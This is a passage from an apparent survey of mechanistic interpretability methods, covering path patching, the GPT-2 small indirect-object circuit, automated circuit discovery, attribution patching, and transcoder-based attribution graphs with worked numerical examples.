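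Vig and colleagues intervened on heads by changing only their attention weights, so they measured the effect of which tokens a head attends to. One of their datasets has sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with stereotyped occupations. On these sentences, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. These results show which heads produce the effect, but not how the heads depend on one another.

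### Nodes and edges

When an experimenter patches a head's output, every later component that reads from the residual stream receives the new value. The result therefore combines all the routes from that head to the output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, separate the routes in a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to its input:

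output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1. The output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. The experimenter now replaces f₀(x) with its value on a different input, 0, in one place or both:

| Where f₀ takes its value from the other input | Output | Drop |
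|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (patching the node) | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 10 |
| Only where f₁ reads it (patching an edge) | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 |
| Only where it goes straight to the output (patching an edge) | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 2 |

Patching the node shows the drop of 10 but not that most of it comes through the second layer. In a transformer, routes can also cancel out. If a head raises the right answer's logit by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through a later head, patching the first head doesn't change the logit, even though both connections matter.

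There are far more edges than nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. This count treats each head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out how much one head, the sender, directly affects a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. The method needs the original prompt about Mary and John and a new one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The new prompt repeats no name and so has no single right answer. There are four runs:

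1. Run the model on the new prompt and store the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its stored original output, but recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation. Record the value that reaches the receiver.
4. Run it on the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver, which takes the value recorded in step 3. Recompute everything after the receiver and read off the logit difference.

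The change in logit difference after patching measures how much the connection matters. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the heads in step 3 isolates the connection between sender and receiver. Otherwise, the sender's new output would change the heads in between, and those changes would also reach the receiver. The MLP layers are free to change, so a "direct" route can pass through MLPs but not through other heads. In step 4, the effect can spread from the receiver by any later route. If the receiver is the final residual stream, no later heads remain, and the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits.

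Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths, so it can test a whole explanation at once. The researcher lists the paths they think matter, feeds a different input to all the others, and measures how much the output changes. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. In that account, an induction head's query and value depend only on the token at the position they come from, and its key depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. They scored explanations on a scale from 0%, which is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, to 100%, which means that the loss stays the same on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%. When they let first-layer heads also pass on information about the token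 at their own position, the score rose to 48.6%. The measure is strict, since errors in opposite directions can't cancel, but the simple account left out much of what these heads were doing.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this kind of result localisation, because it shows which paths matter but not what the components on them compute. Causal scrubbing, a related method, also tests claims about what the components compute. Localisation on one set of prompts does not generally carry over to another.

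### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit traced with path patching is the one for the names task, which is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly so that its findings can be compared with the known circuit.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. At each stage they used path patching to find heads that directly affected those already found, then looked at the new heads' attention patterns and designed experiments to test what the heads did. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes, which together are supposed to detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it, and copy the remaining name.

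| Class | Heads | Where the heads act, and what they attend to | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Word after the first "John" → first "John" | Record that this word follows "John" |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | Second "John" → first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it came before |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Second "John" → word after the first "John" | Supply the same signal by another route |
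| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Last word → second "John" | Turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Last word → "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Last word → "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Last word → names, in varying ways | Take over if the Name Mover Heads are missing |

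Path patching from every head to the logits identified three Name Mover Heads and two Negative Name Mover Heads. Their attention patterns suggested the copying hypothesis, which Wang and colleagues confirmed by testing the OV circuits. They then looked for what makes the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". Because "Mary" appears before any name has been repeated, they reasoned that the keys there could hold little information about the task, so they concentrated on the query at the last word. Path patching found four heads that strongly affected this query, the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching all four connections at once made the Name Mover Heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This change in attention resulted from an intervention, so it is much better evidence than a pattern observed in an ordinary run.

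The S-Inhibition Heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues made altered prompts and patched the heads' outputs from them into runs on the original prompt. Putting random names in the same places keeps the position information but destroys the information about the name. Swapping the first "Mary" and "John" reverses the position information and keeps the name. The resulting logit differences were:

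| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 N

P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, while N is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or reversed name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both kinds of information made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is some of the strongest evidence in the study about what any component does, because ablating the four heads would have shown only that they matter.

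Path patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values found four more heads, all acting at the second "John". Wang and colleagues divided them by attention pattern into two that attend to the first "John" and two that attend to the word after it. On sequences of random tokens, the first pair attended strongly to a token's previous occurrence, and the second pair showed the prefix matching and copying that define an induction head. They then patched in both pairs' outputs from prompts that changed the positions of the repeated name. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Using prompts that changed the repeated name but kept its positions lowered it by less than 8% as much. A final round of path patching, into the Induction Heads' keys, found the two Previous Token Heads.

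The evidence is weaker for some heads in the table than for others. Wang and colleagues found one of the Duplicate Token Heads and two of the Induction Heads in a separate search through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys. They call these three "fuzzy" because the heads also attend to other words, and the fuzzy Duplicate Token Head did not stand out in the random-token test. They did not work out how the Induction Heads, which copy a token in the original account, supply a position here, and they could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John". The circuit consists only of heads, but the main experiments left every MLP layer in place, so the 26 heads don't perform the task by themselves.

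To check for anything they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads had taken over, an example of what is now called self-repair. Of the heads that did not already belong to another class, they kept the eight with the largest effects as backup heads. Only four closely resemble Name Mover Heads, and one of the others mainly attends to "John" and copies it.

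Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how the model would handle new prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should confuse it. They split the prompt into two sentences and put an extra one between them, such as "Mary had a good day". The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior that their analysis of the ordinary prompts does not cover.

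### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for the circuit as a whole. M is the full model and C is the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is mean-ablated, and C \ K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

- *Faithfulness:* |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit should do the task about as well as the model.
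- *Completeness:* for every set K inside C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small. Damaging the circuit and the model in the same way should have the same effect on both.
- *Minimality:* for every head v in C, there should be some set K, not containing v, for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Each head should make a difference in at least some damaged version of the circuit.

To see why faithfulness isn't enough, suppose that head A adds 3 to the logit difference. Head B adds nothing while A works, but adds 2.8 when A is ablated. A researcher who hasn't noticed B proposes a circuit containing only A.

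| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

The smaller circuit is perfectly faithful, since both scores in the first row are 3. But with K = {A}, its incompleteness score is |0 − 2.8| = 2.8, so it wrongly implies that the model fails without A. Adding B to the circuit reduces this score to 0. Removing B from the intact circuit does not change the logit difference, but removing it after A lowers the difference from 2.8 to 0, so B passes the minimality test only with a suitable K, such as {A}.

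The full circuit did well on faithfulness, achieving 87% of the model's performance. The model's score, F(M), was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it. But a simpler circuit without the backup, negative or fuzzy heads came within 0.1. Anyone who judged by faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler circuit and missed half the heads.

Wang and colleagues could not test completeness on every set K, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They tried random sets and whole classes, which gave small incompleteness scores for the full circuit but larger ones for the simpler circuit. They then searched for worse sets by adding heads to K one at a time. At each step they drew a random sample of heads and added the one whose removal changed the circuit's performance most. This search found sets with scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference,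 and similarly high scores for the simpler circuit. The full circuit is therefore incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own definition. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and they couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

Every head passed the minimality test, though some only just. Calculated from the logit differences that Wang and colleagues list, the changes range from about 1% of the original logit difference for two backup heads to about 37% for one Duplicate Token Head. The formula takes the absolute value of the change, so a head can pass by making performance worse. After the other two Name Mover Heads had been removed, removing the third raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Passing shows that a head makes some difference in the damaged circuit, but evidence for its particular role has to come from the other experiments.

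These scores also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, and even when a circuit scores well, a different circuit may score just as well.

### Searching edge by edge

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, the components to treat as nodes, and a threshold τ. The search then runs as follows:

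1. Start with the whole network as the candidate circuit, and begin at the output.
2. Take one edge into the current node and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the candidate's output probabilities now are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
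5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move back to earlier nodes until the search reaches the input.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The resulting circuit included all five types of component in the manual circuit.

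ACDC tests each edge once instead of trying every possible subgraph, so it can miss parts of a circuit. It would discard head B in the example above, because cutting B's connection has no effect while A is working. The order of the tests can also change the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one case. On the names task, ACDC never recovered the negative heads when it used the logit difference as its measure, because cutting them improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. ACDC also takes a lot of compute, because it runs the model again for every edge, and a bigger model has more edges and slower runs.

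### Estimating patches with gradients

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced, replaces these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the measure L with respect to an edge's value, e, gives the slope of L when the value changes slightly. If L kept changing at that rate all the way to the corrupted value, the effect of a patch would be

ΔL ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken on the clean run

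The method needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which yields the gradients for every edge at once. These three passes replace about 32,000 runs in GPT-2 small.

The estimate can be wrong when L is nonlinear. Suppose an edge carries a single number, and L increases by the same amount as that number until the number reaches 1, then stays constant. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, patching the edge lowers L by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives the edge a score of zero. The method also can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, where every gradient is therefore zero.

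Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared attribution patching's estimates with the effects of real patches in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates matched poorly (R² of 0.27) and were about twice as large as the real effects. They also ranked edges by these estimates and compared the rankings with circuits that people had found by hand. Attribution patching did better than ACDC on the names and year tasks, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on the Python task. Inaccurate estimates of edges' effects can therefore still help separate important edges from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to cut the network down and then running ACDC on what remains, a combination that beat attribution patching alone on the Python task.

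When researchers use attribution patching to choose which edges to test with real patches, false negatives are the main danger. Real patches can correct scores that were too high, but nobody tests the edges already removed. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways that attribution patching gives important components low scores. They changed the method to reduce both kinds of failure and added a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

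Hanna and colleagues repaired the flat-gradient problem with integrated gradients. Instead of taking the gradient only on the clean run, they average it over m points between the corrupted input and the clean one:

ΔL ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ (gradient at k/m of the way from corrupted to clean, for k = 1 to m)

In the example with a single number, five steps put the points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is still short of the true −1, but the method now detects the edge, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. In a real model, Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, so each step covers all the edges at once. They found five steps enough, which in theory makes the method five times slower than plain attribution patching but still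 far faster than patching every edge. The method also works with KL divergence. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, a 2025 study, used it for all its circuit discovery.

Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by the circuits they produced on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They patched every edge outside a circuit with its corrupted value and calculated

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

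where m is now the circuit's performance, and b and b′ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. The circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching on every task, and more faithful on many. Circuits built from real patches were sometimes better than both.

The two gradient methods differed in faithfulness even though both found circuits that shared most of their components with those researchers had found by hand. Syed and colleagues had ranked attribution patching above ACDC based on overlap with hand-found circuits. Conmy and colleagues had already warned that these circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. A search can therefore reproduce most of a published circuit and still omit connections necessary for the task.

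## Attribution graphs built from learned features

ACDC and attribution patching find the heads and MLP layers that matter for a task, but people still have to work out what each one does. This is hard because a single head or MLP layer does many unrelated jobs on different texts. Individual neurons are smaller but not much easier to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The probable cause is superposition, where the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

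In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used learned features as their units instead. Their method, developed at Anthropic, produces an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence each other and the output for one prompt. They calculate the graph on a simplified stand-in for the model, so they treat it as a hypothesis about the mechanism and test it by changing features in the original model. How much a graph establishes therefore depends on how well the stand-in matches the model and how easily a wrong graph could pass the tests.

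### Learning the features

Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units. These features describe what the model represents at that layer, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder learns to imitate the computation by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced circuit analysis with transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues extended it.

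They use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at a single layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x^ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over all layers k up to and including ℓ

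JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive on each token.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model, 18L, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest 18L transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

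### Two stand-ins for the model

The *replacement model* uses the transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. Errors can build up across layers because earlier errors alter the inputs to later features. With the largest transcoder for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched 18L's on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the agreement, while leaving out 18L's mistakes may have raised it, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary text.

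A stand-in that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to why the original model gave its answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, with three changes:

1. They freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.
2. They freeze the denominators used in normalisation in the same way.
3. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

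The local replacement model exactly reproduces all the original model's activations and logits on the prompt it was built for. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Even if the transcoder had learned nothing, the error terms would make up the whole difference. It is more useful to measure how much of the graph depends on error terms, and to test whether the two models still match when someone changes an internal value.

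### From edges to a readable graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ · J^ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source feature's activation, d_s^ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector the target feature uses to read the residual stream. The matrix J^ℓ combines all the linear routes between the two features, through the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen patterns. The sum runs from the source feature's layer to the layer before the target feature's.

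Because these routes are linear, the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. For example, if a source feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, another feature contributes 1.5, and an error term contributes −0.5, the target's input is 3. Attribution patching also uses gradients, but only to estimate how the original model would respond to a large change. The edge weights in an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, and the approximation comes from using that model instead of the original.

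Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to one. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences between all pairs of nodes are

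B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The thresholds were chosen by hand to keep graphs readable. On a prompt that the model 18L completes with the acronym of "International Advanced Security Group", the default node threshold of 80% left 55 nodes, and a threshold of 95% left 236.

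People then label the remaining features, mainly from the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, and group similar ones into *supernodes*. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could make all the groupings they needed, but *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed an automatic method to reduce the work.

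The published diagrams show only a selection of supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. The diagrams therefore have no equivalent of the faithfulness score that Wang and colleagues calculated for their 26-head circuit.

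### Changing a feature in the original model

Suppose a graph implies that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C, which makes a certain word more likely. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues suppress A with a method they call *constrained patching*:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a new activation for A, often the original value multiplied by −1, and a range of layers.
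3. Work out how the new activation changes what A writes at each layer in the range, and alter the stored MLP outputs to match.
4. Run the original model with those altered outputs fixed throughout the range and the attention patterns fixed everywhere. MLP layers after the range compute their outputs normally.
5. Compare the later features and the logits with those from the unaltered run.

Fixing the MLP outputs avoids counting A's effect twice. If the experimenter instead added A's new contribution at every layer as the model ran, layer 3 might respond to the change at layer 2 and also receive a change of its own. But with the outputs fixed, nothing inside the range can respond, so the experiment misses any knock-on effects there.

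Ameisen and colleagues point out that this experiment is almost certain to confirm the direct edge from A to B. With attention frozen, A's effect on B's input is given by the same linear calculation that produced the edge. The informative result is whether C and the output word then change as the graph implies.

Other choices make the tests easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes at once, tried several end layers, and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero didn't change the output enough. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so removing them leaves the rest in place.

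### Adding 36 and 59

Their most detailed example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". The graph contains several parallel paths. On one, features for numbers of roughly the right size, such as "about 30" and "about 59", lead to features for a sum of about 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of final digits, which leads to features for a sum ending in 5. The paths converge on features for a sum ending in 95, and Haiku answers 95.

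Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for the pair of final digits a *lookup table* feature, and simple algebra shows why some such intermediate step is needed. Before the threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly has an input of the form u(a) + v(b). Suppose there were a feature for "the sum is 5", active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs satisfy

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

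If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where it should be inactive. A feature for a single combination of digits avoids this problem, and several such features can feed into a feature for the sum.

The interventions supported the view that Haiku handles the final digit and rough size separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the later final-digit features also weakened, but the features for a sum of about 92 were mostly unaffected. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size did the reverse. When they suppressed the lookup table features for 6 and 9, Haiku's likely answers spread over a range of about five numbers.

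Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into simple digit arithmetic that seems to explain Haiku's answers after features are suppressed. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which would fit if the model kept the tens digit and got the final digit by adding 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should produce 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91.

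The graph implies only that suppressing either final digit should change the answer's last digit but leave its approximate size the same, and both 98 and 91 fit that. The experiments are therefore good evidence for separate paths, but they don't show how the model chooses a final digit when part of one path is missing.

Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features by plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, instead of guessing its role from example texts. They found they had made many labelling mistakes, such as taking a lookup table feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. Most features can't be checked this way because nobody can list all their possible inputs, and the researchers expect worse mistakes for those related to, say, refusing requests.

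They also compared the addition features using the transcoder's weights, which don't depend on the prompt. Across all features, these weights are hard to interpret because many link features that are never active together, so those links never affect the output. Among features that are active on addition problems, most connections made sense and matched the pattern in the graph for 36 + 59.

That may still not be the best description of how the model adds. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe an attribution graph as a trace of a single execution. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. They cite separate evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Transcoder graphs of the same task show lookup table features instead of this structure.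 They suggest that training a transcoder to be sparse can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features, even when the transcoder gives the right outputs.

### Checking the graphs with numbers

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error terms. Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from one feature and 25% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its own input from a word in the prompt and 20% from another error node. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt, here 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The *completeness score* also gives partial credit for influence that starts at an error node but passes through a feature. It averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output, here (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.80) / 1.75 ≈ 0.77.

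For these checks, Ameisen and colleagues used 18L and its 10-million-feature transcoder, so the results are not measurements of Haiku.

| Result | What it measures | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness 0.80 | Explained share of the inputs to influential nodes | One example graph, before pruning |
| Replacement 0.61 | Share of influence traced back to the prompt's tokens | The same graph |
| Spearman correlation 0.72 | Whether features with more influence in the graph have larger effects on later features when ablated | Average over 20 prompts |
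| Cosine similarity of about 0.8 | Whether a perturbation changes the original and the local replacement model in the same direction | One layer after the perturbation |

The first two scores belong to a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". Separate transcoders for each layer gave a similar completeness score on this prompt, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) later improved the training by limiting the number of active features across all layers together instead of in each layer separately. On graphs for 100 prompts, it reports that this change raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902. The base models and prompts differ, so these scores can't be compared directly with those for 18L.

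Both scores describe only the graph. A high score means that features, rather than error terms, supply most of the influence, but the original model might still compute the answer differently. The Spearman correlation of 0.72 is better evidence because it comes from changing features in the original model. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Total influence was also better than direct edges at predicting how much ablating a feature changed the output. However, the correlation ignores whether one feature excites or suppresses another, and some of it probably results from the setup, since freezing attention almost guarantees the effects along direct edges.

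To compare the two models more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in each and measured how the activations changed. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. In their more detailed results, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the perturbation and the layer. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer. Errors in the size of the changes grew much faster than errors in their direction, possibly because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation fixed.

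The graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's effect one or two layers later than for a long chain of effects. Larger transcoders matched 18L's next tokens more often but its response to perturbations slightly less well, so a transcoder can evidently reproduce outputs better without representing the mechanism better.

The cross-layer design may contribute to this. For a prompt about capitals that ends "Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1 that write to many later layers. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it doesn't show the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if 18L works that way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

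*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean model whose true computation is known. The transcoder turned a circuit with several successive steps into a sum of single-step circuits that gave the same outputs. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this because one feature that writes to many layers can replace several active features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

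Some prompts produce graphs of little use. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the refusal features became active. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though the model's answer may depend on a feature having been suppressed.

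### Why the head attended there

The most serious omission is how the model computes its attention patterns. Freezing the patterns makes the graph's edges linear, but the graph then covers the heads' OV circuits and not the QK circuits that determine where the heads attend.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate a limit of attribution graphs with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku completes it with "Sally", and the graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word and not another. The standard account of induction heads, which comes from earlier work on two-layer models, explains the choice. These heads attend to "Sally" because it followed the previous "Aunt".

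An attribution graph of the names task would have the same gap. The S-Inhibition Heads make GPT-2 small prefer "Mary" largely by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend. A graph with frozen attention could show features of "Mary" reaching the output through the Name Mover Heads, but not how the S-Inhibition Heads change where those heads attend.

The validation experiments don't reveal the gap, because constrained patching also holds the attention patterns fixed. If suppressing a feature would normally make a head attend to a different word, the experiment prevents that change. A graph can therefore pass its tests on a prompt where attention is the deciding step, even though both the graph and the tests leave that step out. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies where they thought attention mattered less, and say that in many other cases the graphs were essentially useless. Hanna, Piotrowski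 and colleagues (2025), who describe an open-source implementation of the method called *circuit-tracer*, also warn that the circuits often miss features relevant to attention.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include the missing step. Before the softmax function turns them into weights, a head's attention scores depend on the residual stream at two positions, the query's and the key's. If x_q and x_k are the vectors there, the score is proportional to x_qᵀ W_QK x_k. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the product gives

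score ∝ Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms that involve a bias or an error

where i runs over the features active at the query position and j over those at the key position. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With invented numbers, a query feature active at 2 and a key feature active at 3, with a value of 0.5 in the brackets, add 3 to the total. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition *QK attribution* and list the pairs from largest to smallest.

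They also need to know which heads produced each edge in the graph. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge could involve a chain of heads. The contribution of head h to an edge from feature s to feature t is then

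a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · (attention weight of h between the two positions)

In exchange, they gave up the transcoders' linear treatment of MLP layers. Edges that pass through an MLP layer are gradients of a nonlinear function, which may be accurate only for inputs close to the prompt under study.

The heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the Aunt Sally prompt gave high scores to names in general, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle added to the score. Another group of heads had already copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". This result agrees with the usual account of induction heads and also identifies the information in the queries and keys that produces the match.

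Kamath and colleagues then tested the account while letting attention change. They selected about 3–10% of the heads and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where it entered those heads' attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change so many heads partly because heads in later layers began to attend to "Sally" when the original ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Freezing attention can therefore hide self-repair as well as the reason a head attends to a word.

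Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to retrieve a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The two groups of heads behaved the same way on the statements 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23. In both cases, the model seems to check an answer with a separate mechanism from the one that calculates it.

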